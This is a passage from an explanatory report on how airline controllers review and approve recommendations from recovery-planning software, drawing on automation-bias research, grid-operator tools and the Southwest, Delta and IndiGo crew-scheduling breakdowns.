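The psychologist Amos Tversky called this way of choosing "elimination by aspects", in which a person rejects an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits. Pilots who chose the computer's route did so because it was the only one left. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

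A controller could easily make the same mistake with a recovery plan. Suppose the solver's plan depends on a repair finishing at 14:00. She works out an alternative but rejects it because 12 passengers would miss their connections. She then approves the solver's plan without asking the mechanic whether 14:00 is realistic. Her review would look thorough because the log would show that she considered two options.

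Six of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion avoided the poor route, which happens to match the 60% catch rate in the invented example. With so few pilots, the true rate for this one problem could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. Across that range, the threshold at which a review is worthwhile would fall from 5.3% to 1.6%. An airline should therefore measure its own reviewers' catch rate before relying on any figure.

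### The same experiment with dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. The researchers wanted to know when and how the computer's suggestions improved or worsened the dispatchers' planning.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on the results from both the pilots and the dispatchers. They found that a recommendation shown early in a person's analysis can change how they understand the situation as well as which solution they prefer. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

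Smith and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean the tendency of software to fail in situations that its design does not cover. They say this can happen because designers fail to foresee a situation, deliberately simplify the problem to save time or money, misjudge how the system will behave, or make a programming mistake. Treating a forecast as certain or a mechanic's estimate as a fixed time is a simplification.

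Companies usually guard against brittleness by having a person make the final decision. The 1997 paper shows that this protection is weaker when the software influences how the person sees the problem before she has formed her own view.

This makes the timing of advice important. At Alaska Airlines, Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, according to Aerospace America. Unlike the pilots who received a route at the start, the dispatchers have already started their own analysis when a suggestion arrives. This may be one reason they turned down so many suggestions, but nobody appears to have tested it.

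### What time pressure changes

Layton and colleagues do not mention a time limit for each case. Two of the sketching pilots made six attempts at a route in case 3. A controller with five minutes to decide might have time for only one.

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988) studied how people choose between gambles when time is short. Participants worked faster, looked at less of the information, and more often compared options one feature at a time. In computer simulations, simple rules such as elimination by aspects did better than a thorough method that ran out of time. A controller who rejects options on a single criterion may therefore be using her few minutes well. The danger is that she applies the criterion only to her own alternatives and not to the software's plan.

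In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked participants to solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who tended to rely on the AI too much used the help differently from those who didn't. A tool that works well in a quiet training room may therefore work less well during a storm, and two controllers may respond differently to the same pressure.

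Time pressure also makes accepting good advice more valuable. If a controller would need ten minutes to find a plan and has only four, a solver that is usually right is better than nothing. But four minutes is too short to check whether the solver is wrong this time, so her approval adds little protection unless she immediately spots a familiar kind of problem.

### Automation bias outside the control centre

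Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid. Some students followed the aid's advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it, and others missed problems because the aid had not alerted them. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task than those whose aid was very reliable but not perfect.

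The second kind of error is easy to forget when an airline designs an approval process. A duty manager can reject only the plans she receives. If the software fails to detect that a crew is about to run out of hours, she receives no plan to review, and people who have come to expect an alert may not check for themselves.

As Akhtar pointed out, very little research of this kind has studied controllers. More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, even though both groups had been trained in the use of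 AI.

That trial was small, and written cases are easier to study than a live emergency, but its results suggest that newer software and some training do not remove the problem. Language models may even add to it, because they can produce fluent explanations for wrong answers.

### People also reject good advice

A reviewer who distrusts the software can do as much damage as one who trusts it too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. In some of the experiments, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person after seeing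 similar mistakes.

A controller who remembers the solver sending a crew to an airport with no hotel rooms may reject its next ten plans, even if eight of them are good.

It is hard to tell from an airline's figures how often this happens, because an acceptance rate like the one for Flyways doesn't separate sensible refusals from missed savings.

Case 4 of the flight-planning experiment shows why rejecting a computer's recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. A single storm near Dallas lay between Albuquerque and New Orleans. Going north saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting that way. A third of the pilots went south to be safer. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right, since the pilots may have valued safety and fuel differently or had different experience with such storms.

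An airline that wants to count wrongly rejected plans therefore has to decide what it values before it looks at the results. Otherwise it may mistake a dispatcher's caution for stubbornness.

### Whether a person and a computer do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses 106 experiments to test the usual argument for human approval, that people and software catch each other's mistakes. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

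A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the software is wrong with probability p. A reviewer rejects a share h of its wrong plans and a share f of its good ones, and each time she makes her own plan, which is good with probability q. If all errors are equally costly, her review improves the results only when

p × h × q > (1 − p) × f × (1 − q)

Suppose a controller rejects 60% of the software's bad plans and 5% of its good ones, and 80% of her replacement plans are good. These figures are invented. She would repair 48% of the bad plans and spoil 1% of the good ones, so she would repair more plans than she spoils if the software is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

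| Good plans per 1,000 | Software wrong 5% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 800 | 800 |
| Software alone | 950 | 990 |
| Software with a reviewer | About 965 | About 985 |

The reviewer has the same skills in both columns. Her review increases the number of good plans by about 15 when the software is mediocre and reduces it by about five when the software is very good. This drop happens because very good software makes few errors for her to catch and produces many good plans that she might reject by mistake.

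Human approval can still be useful when the software is good, but an airline can't assume that adding a person to every decision will improve the average result. The calculation counts every error equally, whereas an airline may willingly accept five slightly more expensive plans to avoid one that strands 2,000 passengers. The reviewer may also know something the software doesn't, perhaps because of a call from the hangar, which would raise h without raising f. And the law requires some signatures whatever the calculation shows.

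Most of the 106 experiments in the review used tasks with a known answer, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake, but recovery plans seldom have a known answer. The studies were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they involved older AI. Newer systems may be better at many tasks, which would make it harder for a person to improve on their output in routine tasks.

### How far the old experiments apply today

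The 1990s planning tool ran on a Macintosh, worked on one flight at a time, and gave no range of possible outcomes for the weather. A modern tool can forecast a range of delays, which would address the weakness behind case 3, provided the solver uses the range and not just its middle value.

In other ways, reviewing a recommendation was probably easier in the experiment than it is in a control centre today. Each pilot could see the whole problem on two screens and sketch an alternative route in minutes. A SWISS controller can't do that for a plan that changes 100 rotations, and may have to judge it mostly from a summary. This is closer to the pilots' quick look at the national map than to their leg-by-leg sketching.

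The setting also differed from a real control centre. The pilots worked alone, had no telephone ringing and knew that nobody would fly the routes. In a control centre, a colleague at the next desk might mention that the storm is growing, or might assume that the person approving the plan has already checked.

Every pilot in the flight-planning experiment reached case 3 after two cases in which the computer gave sound advice, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated the case 3 advice if it had come first. Controllers may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. This probably makes them less watchful, but the experiment didn't test it.

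The percentages from case 3 therefore shouldn't be applied to today's tools. The explanation is more likely to apply, because it depends on what a person looks at and in what order. An early answer can still lead someone to skip the work that would have shown them the problem.

### What staff lose when they stop making plans

People may also become worse at judging plans if they rarely make their own. Evidence from the cockpit suggests that thinking skills can decline more than physical ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and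 recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

A controller's job is almost entirely this kind of thinking. She has to remember which crews are close to their limits, predict where a delay will spread and recognise when a record can't be right.

Evidence from doctors suggests that skills could fade within months when people work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the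 study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

No comparable study of airline controllers seems to exist. SWISS controllers still make most changes without the software, so they get plenty of practice at small repairs. They may get much less practice at assigning a whole day's aircraft, which used to be a daily task, and new staff may never learn to do it by hand.

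Controllers' lack of practice would show when the software is unavailable. If it fails for one shift a year and five controllers take turns at the desk, each would plan a shift by hand about once every five years. On most other days, the lack of practice would be harder to see, because controllers would still approve plans at the usual rate. The main difference would be that they noticed fewer of the bad ones.

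Making controllers plan by hand more often leads to some worse decisions, as in case 2, where four of the ten unaided pilots chose the route that burned more fuel. A worse decision about an overnight aircraft swap may cost a few hundred euros, but during a storm it could mean missing the last chance to get a crew home within its legal hours.

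## Designing the sign-off and checking that it works

An airline can ask a controller to choose a plan, approve one, or stop one before a deadline. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people and computers share control of underwater vehicles, set out a scale for such arrangements. The familiar ten-level version runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts alone regardless of human input.

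### What silence means

Four arrangements from the middle of the scale are the most useful in a control centre. The recovery decisions in the last column are suggestions.

| Form of sign-off | Level | If the controller says nothing | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options | 2–3 | Nobody has decided, and the current schedule continues | Large disruptions with real trade-offs and some time to think |
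| Approving one plan | 5 | The plan does not go ahead | Aircraft swaps and crew changes |
| Timed veto | 6 | The software carries out the plan, whether or not she has read it | Small changes that staff can easily undo |
| Review after execution | 7 | The plan is already in effect and stays there | Frequent, cheap changes, such as rebooking one passenger onto a half-empty flight |

A controller's silence is most ambiguous under a timed veto, because she may agree with the plan, be on the telephone or never have seen it. If she opens 70% of the notices before their deadlines and catches 60% of the bad plans she opens, she stops only 42% of the bad plans. The software should therefore record whether she opened each notice. If an unopened plan could do more than minor damage, it should go to a deputy instead of taking effect. A timed veto also can't replace a legally required signature.

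A reviewer who sees a decision only after it has been carried out mostly judges the software's settings. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement that railways are exploring. The software reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors later adjust its priorities or how long a delay must be before it acts.

One tool can work at several levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airline could let software find every legal crew by itself and still have a person choose one.

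The level of automation specifies who may act, but not how carefully that person checks the recommendation. Two airlines could both require approval at level 5, yet their staff could do very different amounts of checking. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that levels-of-automation models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Recommendations compared with help for a pilot's own reasoning

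In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked whether software might help people more by supporting their own reasoning than by giving them an answer. They had 32 professional pilots choose airports for three diversions in an Airbus A320 simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet tool, with eight pilots per version.

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency began |
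|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | A table of airports with weather, runways, fuel and flying time |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table, ranked, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems marked in yellow or red | The same table, with the marks adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | The table with the marks | The ranked table with recommendations |

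In the third diversion, the tool's recommendation had a hidden flaw. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. In the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover ran out of room. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the data in the table.

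Six of the eight pilots given recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight in the baseline group, four given continuous support and three given both. Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant. The drop from six with recommendations alone to three with both is weaker evidence that adding continuous support helped. By a standard calculation, a drop at least that large would occur about 16% of the time even if adding continuous support made no difference.

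The two pilots in the recommendations group who considered traffic had both set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves. This agrees with the results of the flight-planning experiments of the 1990s, although the tool and the emergencies were different.

Berlin was a good choice, but the tool marked its slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots with the coloured marks found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it.

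Recommendations did not always save time either. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than the baseline group. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of help were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots with the recommendation alone had to check it first. In the airport closure, which was not urgent, the versions made no clear difference to decision time.

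The groups were small, and each pilot worked without the usual second pilot. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. The study is still unusually close to airline control centre work, because the participants were professionals making a realistic choice with incomplete information.

Continuous support for a controller could show her throughout the shift which aircraft have no slack and which reserve crews remain, so she would have a rough plan before a disruption. This may help less on a chaotic day. The pilots' preparation was less useful after the engine failure, which kept them busy for several minutes, and in the airport closure, because they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing.

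Some pilots suggested that the tool show its recommendation only after they had made their own choice. In a control centre this need not take extra time, because the controller can type her own choice in one line, such as "use the aircraft at the hangar", while the solver runs for three minutes. If the solver's plan differs, she has a reason to ask why.

### A control room that offers several plans

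Electricity grid operators also have to repair a network when part of it overloads. They can sometimes relieve a crowded line cheaply by changing how lines connect inside a substation. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that suggests such changes at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Operators use it the evening before, when they can wait an hour for an answer. The first version covered nine substations.

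The main screen is a table of plans, including the default of changing nothing. For each hour of the next day, it shows how heavily each plan would load the busiest line, both normally and if any one part of the grid failed. It also shows how many substations each plan changes and how complicated the resulting layout is. The operator can open a plan to examine each possible failure and each switch. She then chooses a plan, perhaps using information the software didn't have.

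A plan's row therefore contains evidence for and against it. One plan may remove nearly all the overloads but require several switching operations, while another may require only one but leave an overload at 08:00. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) says this layout makes the plans easier to explain, but notes that an operator can't enter her own plan and compare it with the software's. It proposes adding that function, and an alert when the tool recommends something operators have never seen.

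Viebahn and colleagues also found that having many options can overwhelm people. The software groups similar plans and picks representatives from each group, which still leaves 20 to 30 plans for a day. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which the developers update about once a month after reviewing new plans with operators.

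An airline can choose the types of recovery plan a month ahead, though not the plans themselves. The screen might always offer one plan that delays the flight, one that swaps the aircraft and one that cancels the flight. Three plans that delay the flight by 60, 65 and 70 minutes would give the controller very little to choose between.

The tool's plans often reduce the load on crowded power lines by 10 to 20%, but Viebahn and colleagues report no controlled test of whether operators make better choices with it. The table would also work less well for airlines, because engineers can calculate line loading but an airline would have to guess how much passenger goodwill it would lose.

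A follow-up from TenneT, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), shows that a menu of plans can be incomplete without anyone noticing. The goal was to find every plan that no other plan beats on all counts. Treating consecutive hours with the same grid layout as one block made a complete search possible. After lengthy preparatory calculations, this search took under three minutes for one very congested day. It found plans with few switching operations and no calculated overloads, even if one part of the grid failed. An evolutionary search, which improves a population of plans by trial and error, found no plan without overloads.

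This result covers a single day and treats the forecast as certain. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions. An airline's solver also stops before it has checked every possible plan, so its screen should label the second plan "the best alternative found" and let the controller ask for another.

### What the approver needs on screen

The invented long-haul swap from the discussion of gates shows how little space the essentials take. At 15:19 the supervisor could see this:

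| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Changes from the current plan | The 16:30 flight leaves at 17:45 with the second aircraft; the first aircraft takes tomorrow's 08:00 flight; the crew stays the same |
| Facts that would reverse the advice | The second aircraft isn't ready by 18:30, or the first isn't repaired in time for the 08:00 flight |
| Best alternative found | Wait for the repair and call a reserve crew; leave at 21:00 at the earliest and keep the second aircraft free |
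| Time left | 51 minutes, because towing must start by 16:10 |
| What staff can't easily undo | The swap, once fuelling starts |

The second row shows her the two facts worth a phone call. The software could find such facts by running the solver again with each doubtful fact changed, but ten facts at three minutes each would take half an hour on one machine. Recalculating only the two best plans would take seconds and would show when the alternative becomes better than the recommendation, though it could miss a third plan that beats both.

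Each plan should appear with the same measures beside it, so that the supervisor applies every criterion to both.

The time left is calculated backward, in the same way as an escalation deadline. Mussi and colleagues call the result the "last time to decide". In the swap it is 16:10, 140 minutes before the crew's latest departure. The screen should sort decisions by this time, not by when the problem is expected. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes an operator who starts work at 07:00 with two possible incidents ahead, at 08:30 and 09:00. The only action available for the first takes so long to set up that she has only a couple of minutes to decide, although the incident is an hour and a half away.

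Another row, headed "not considered", could list what the tool left out, such as hotel space or traffic at the other airport. Pilots' questions to Zhang and colleagues suggest this would help. Three pilots asked why the tool recommended a particular airport, but 17 asked exactly what its figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach. The general warning in the experiment evidently wasn't enough, so the list should be specific to the plan and close to the approval button.

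A sign-off can show too much information. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the quick overview was the tool's greatest benefit, yet six found the amount of information overwhelming. One pointed out that he didn't need to read that visibility was good. Facts that are normal and the same in both plans can stay hidden until someone asks for them.

### Approving a plan with dozens of changes

The grid operator TenneT counts the number of switching operations as a disadvantage of a plan, and an airline could treat schedule changes the same way. It could use the solver to find the cheapest plan under each of several limits on the number of changes.

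| Most changes allowed | Expected cost of the disruption |
|---|---|
| 5 | €210,000 |
| 15 | €172,000 |
| 40 | €160,000 |
| 100 | €158,000 |

The last 60 changes save €2,000. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error costs €5,000, they add €3,000 in expected losses, so the controller should prefer the plan with 40 changes, which also gives her less to review.

Those 40 changes can often be split into separate approvals. A program can link any two changes that share an aircraft, a crew or connecting passengers, and the controller then approves or rejects each cluster of linked changes separately. If she dislikes one crew change, she can reject its cluster and keep the rest. With a single approval for the whole plan, she would have to accept that change or lose the other 39. Gate 3 has to check that each cluster is legal without the others.

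Some plans only work if controllers carry out the stages in order. For a plan with four stages, the program then needs to check four schedules, one after each stage, instead of the 16 it would have to check if controllers could approve any combination. A sequence also lets the controller approve the changes due in the next two hours and leave tomorrow's until the forecast is better.

When a cluster is still too large to read, the software can list its riskiest changes: those that use the last reserve crew, bring someone within 30 minutes of a duty limit or depend on an old record. Reading a random selection works less well. If three of the 40 changes are wrong and the controller reads ten at random, she misses all three about 41% of the time. She should still read a few random ones, because a list of known risks can't include unforeseen problems.

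Because small changes can add up, the screen also needs totals for the whole plan, such as the number of reserve crews and spare aircraft left at the end.

### Running the tool without acting on it

An airline can first run the software on live data without showing its plans to the controllers. Specialists later compare those plans with what the controllers decided. Without any risk to the schedule, this reveals plans that break a rule, arrive after the decision window or rely on a false record. The plans are hidden because a controller who had seen them would no longer be deciding independently.

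The trial has to be long enough to include severely disrupted days. At about seven such days a year, a three-month trial would include about two on average, but if those days fell at random, it would have about a one in six chance of including none. Replaying past storms would make up for missing days, provided the airline kept the data as controllers saw them at the time, before staff corrected them.

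In a second phase, controllers could see the software's plan after committing to their own. The airline would learn how often they wished they had chosen the software's plan, and in which cases both plans seemed wrong.

None of this tests human approval, since nobody has approved anything yet.

### Putting known errors into a simulator

To measure how many bad plans controllers catch, the airline must know which plans are bad. It can plant errors in a simulator, as Zhang and colleagues in effect did with Hanover. Realistic errors include a maintenance check wrongly recorded as complete, a crew hotel with no rooms and two flights that depend on the same reserve crew. The exercise should also include a crew running out of duty hours with no alert, to test whether anyone notices.

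The exercise should also include sound plans, because otherwise a controller could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose 20 controllers each review two flawed plans among many sound ones, and together they catch 24 of the 40 flaws. The catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 45% and 74%, or in a wider range if a few controllers or one easy flaw account for most of the result. The airline can also give half the controllers a different approval screen and compare how many flaws each group catches.

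The result will probably overstate how often people catch bad plans. If a quarter of the plans in a session are bad, people soon start looking for them. Adding an occasional flawed plan to ordinary training exercises would reduce this effect. Nobody should plant one in live operations, where anyone who missed it would be approving a bad plan for real flights.

### Recording why controllers say no

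In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed layouts to operators at grid companies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They converted the answers into constraints for the software.

Each time staff override an AI recommendation, an airline could ask them why. Choosing from a short list of reasons is quicker than typing an answer, and each reason calls for a different response.

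| Reason for the override | Example | What the airline can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The hotel is full | Connect the solver to that information |
| A rule is missing or wrong | A labour agreement has changed | Correct the solver and the separate checker |
| The controller values something differently | She wants to keep a school group together | Have managers decide how much it is worth |
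| The plan seems too risky | The storm may not clear in time | Compare the forecast with what happened |
| She had no time to check it | Three minutes were left | Produce smaller plans or send them earlier |

If the person signing off edits the plan instead of rejecting it, the record should keep both versions. During a storm, they may click the first reason on the list just to clear the screen, so the software should let them complete the entry later in the shift.

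An objection such as "We never swap aircraft after 20:00" may reflect a real shortage of night staff or a habit from a fleet the airline no longer flies. If the airline converts it directly into a solver constraint, nobody sees the plans it rules out. Each new constraint should therefore have an owner and a review date.

### Why a 98% approval rate proves little

Three very different control centres could each report that controllers approve 98% of the software's recommendations. The numbers are invented and are per 1,000 recommendations.

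| | Excellent advice, careful review | Poor advice, careless review | Poor advice, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Good ones rejected | 11 | 5 | 18 |
| All rejections | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong ones carried out | 1 | 85 | 98 |

The second centre carried out 85 times as many wrong plans as the first, but it might even look better judged by its override records alone, because 15 of its 20 rejections were justified, compared with 9 of 20 in the first.

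An airline can get the missing information by auditing approved plans. It can choose 50 at random and have experienced controllers from another shift examine them, using only what was known at the time of approval. If the auditors recognise every error, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least one in the second centre and a 5% chance in the first. A planted-error test would also distinguish the two centres, because the careful reviewers catch 90% of bad plans and the careless ones catch 15%.

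Review time is weaker evidence. A controller who approves a plan with 40 changes after eight seconds can't have read it, but one who leaves it open for ten minutes may be dealing with something else.

### Plans that nobody carried out

Comparing the outcomes of accepted and rejected advice can make controllers' judgement look worse than it is. Suppose disruptions cost €10,000 on average when controllers accepted the software's plan and €40,000 when they used their own. They may have rejected the software's plan mainly during storms, when any plan would have been expensive.

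The useful comparison is between two plans for the same disruption, but the airline only sees how one of them turns out. It can estimate how the rejected plan would have gone by replaying it with the actual weather and repair times. This works fairly well for a swap of two parked aircraft but badly for a cancellation, which would have changed who needed seats, which crews were free and what controllers did next. The replay also needs cost estimates that don't come from the solver, because the solver's own estimates would favour its plan.

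For low-risk decisions, the airline could compare the software's plans with controllers' plans by choosing between them at random. When an overnight plan from each is legal and the two are similar in cost, a program picks one, so that neither kind is used mainly on easier nights. If the true difference is €1,000 a plan and results typically vary by €8,000, the airline needs about 1,000 plans of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. At the rate SWISS publishes optimiser results, that would take about ten months.

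Choosing between plans at random isn't acceptable when one looks less safe. In those cases, the best available evidence comes from a panel that reviews both plans without knowing which one controllers used or how the day ended. A panel that knows the outcome may condemn a sensible decision because an aircraft broke down an hour later.

### What the airline needs before it relaxes review

These tests belong in the airline's safety management system, the formal process an airline uses to find hazards, reduce their risk and check that its measures work. US and European rules require airlines to have one. A change from approval to a timed veto should go through that process as a new operating procedure would, even if the software stays the same. A named manager would be responsible for the risk, and controllers could report problems confidentially.

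The records also need protection from misuse. If managers rank controllers by how often they override the software, controllers will stop overriding it or stop giving honest reasons. Airlines should use the results of planted-error tests to improve screens and training before using them to judge individual controllers.

People still carry out every action with TenneT's tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* argues that operators should try more automated arrangements only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. An airline could apply this by relaxing sign-off for one class of plan at a time. The numbers below are a starting point for discussion, not an industry standard.

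| Step | Evidence needed first | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|
| From a hidden trial to human approval | Several months of plans, including severe days, with no illegal plan passing the separate checker | An illegal plan passes the checker |
| From approval to a timed veto | 300 comparable plans audited without a serious error | A serious error, or many unopened notices |
| From a timed veto to later review | A further 300 audited plans, and proof that staff can undo the action | A serious error, or an action that staff couldn't undo in time |

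The figure of 300 plans, worked out for the risk classes, assumes the audit finds no errors. If it finds one, the airline needs about 475 plans to be equally sure that fewer than 1% are wrong, and if it finds two, it needs about 630. The count applies to one version of the software and one class of plan. After a major update, the airline should at least replay the old cases before relying on the earlier total.

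Relaxing review also removes a source of evidence. Under a timed veto, most plans take effect without a recorded opinion from anyone, so a fall in overrides becomes weak evidence that people agree with the plans. The airline must continue the random audits and may need more of them.

The system's record on ordinary days doesn't justify a timed veto during a severe storm, so the airline should return to full approval for such days. Switching back is hard for controllers. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automated jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, which concerns air traffic management, warns that taking over from automation under stress may take longer than handling the same situation without it. The airline should therefore switch the evening before, when the forecast worsens, so that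 the morning shift starts with its own understanding of the schedule.

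## Three breakdowns: Southwest 2022, Delta 2024 and IndiGo 2025

Southwest Airlines in December 2022, Delta Air Lines in July 2024 and IndiGo, India's largest airline, in December 2025 each cancelled thousands of flights within a few days because they could not match crews to flights.

| | Southwest | Delta | IndiGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 December 2022 to 2 January 2023 | Five days from 19 July 2024 | 3 to 5 December 2025 (the worst days) |
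| Cancelled flights | About 16,900 | About 7,000 | 2,507 |
| Passengers affected | Over 2 million | 1.3 to 1.4 million | Over 300,000 |
| What started it | A winter storm | A faulty software update | Tighter limits on pilots' duty |
| What the airline lacked | Current crew assignments | Current crew locations | Spare crew hours |

In these breakdowns, the data failed, staff could not keep up, or the schedule had too little margin. More careful sign-off would have helped little with any of these problems. None of the three is a documented case of a controller approving a bad AI recommendation. The closest is a union complaint that Southwest's software produced recovery plans with little regard for crews, but no public record shows how anyone reviewed those plans.

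For each airline, this section examines what information the software no longer had, how much work that left for people, who could cut the schedule and when they did, and what restored control.

### Southwest: crew records that fell behind

Southwest's chief operating officer told the US Senate that a weather problem became a crew problem within three days (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). The storm was worse than forecast. Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at Denver, its largest station, from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December. It did the same at Chicago Midway, its second largest, from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. A quarter of its flight crews start and finish their duties at those two airports.

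Southwest's crews generally work for three days at a time, flying across the network. If a crew is stuck in Denver on Thursday, a Friday flight from Phoenix might have no pilots, even if the weather in Phoenix is good.

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. As the storm moved east, communication between the control centre, the airports and the crew schedulers deteriorated, and the airline began cancelling flights one after another at short notice. The cancellations changed crew schedules faster than the schedulers could enter the changes, and without current schedules the software could not reassign crews.

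The software never stopped running. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, later said it was trying to solve problems "that were already in the past". Suppose a pilot's 14:00 flight is cancelled at 13:30, but nobody updates her record until 17:00. Until then, the software treats her as busy, and a 16:00 flight she could have flown has no pilot.

Murray (2023), president of the Southwest pilots' union, told the same hearing that the airline's software was also badly connected. One program, Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews. Another, SkySolver, then searched for pilots and flight attendants, but its solutions could conflict with Baker's plan. The IrrOptimizer at SWISS avoids this conflict by planning aircraft and crews together. Murray added that other airlines used SkySolver during the storm without trouble, so he blamed Southwest's processes more than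 the product.

By 24 December the crew schedulers had told dispatchers they could not handle any more questions. They were tracking crews by hand, which meant more calls, and crews spent hours on hold. Some crews had no hotel room and could not get the rest they needed before flying again, so the schedulers had to find replacements for them too. The union estimates that over 1,000 pilots were on duty for more than 15 hours. On the night of 26 December, Watterson told staff that schedulers were matching crews to aircraft manually because the technology could not do it.

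Southwest had plenty of pilots. According to Murray, between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers to wherever the airline thought it needed them. One pilot did nothing but travel this way for five days and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base. The airline also flew 517 aircraft empty to reposition them, many on routes where it had cancelled the passenger flights.

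### The cut on 26 December

On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel two thirds of its flights for the next three days. This was five days after the storm began and two days after the crew problem became obvious. Neither Watterson nor Murray names the person who made the decision. The airline used the three days to move crews and aircraft into position and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

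Watterson considers the cut a success because the full schedule then ran with few problems. Murray says Southwest "cut with an axe", cancelling flights it considered uncrewed although nearly all had a captain and first officer assigned. These cancellations broke more connections between crews and aircraft.

They may both be right. A deep cut to the schedule slows the flow of new changes even if the airline chooses badly which flights to cancel, but an airline that chooses them from out-of-date crew records will waste some of its crews.

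They also disagree about the cause. When Cantwell (2023), the senator chairing the hearing, asked about the software, Watterson said that the root cause was poor resilience to winter weather and that Southwest needed more de-icing equipment. Murray said the union had warned about crew scheduling for years. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida had led to over 2,200 cancellations in a similar breakdown. Neither man is neutral, since Watterson ran the operation and the union negotiates with the company. But the near-total shutdowns at Denver and Midway had ended by the close of 23 December, and the disruption lasted almost another week. The crew backlog therefore better explains why the disruption continued after the storm had started it.

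### What the US government found

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) deals with how Southwest treated its passengers and does not settle that argument. The department closed a separate investigation into whether the airline had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, without making a finding.

The department found three kinds of violation:

- **Telephone help.** The call centre could not handle the volume. Southwest's own website warned of average waits of over two hours.
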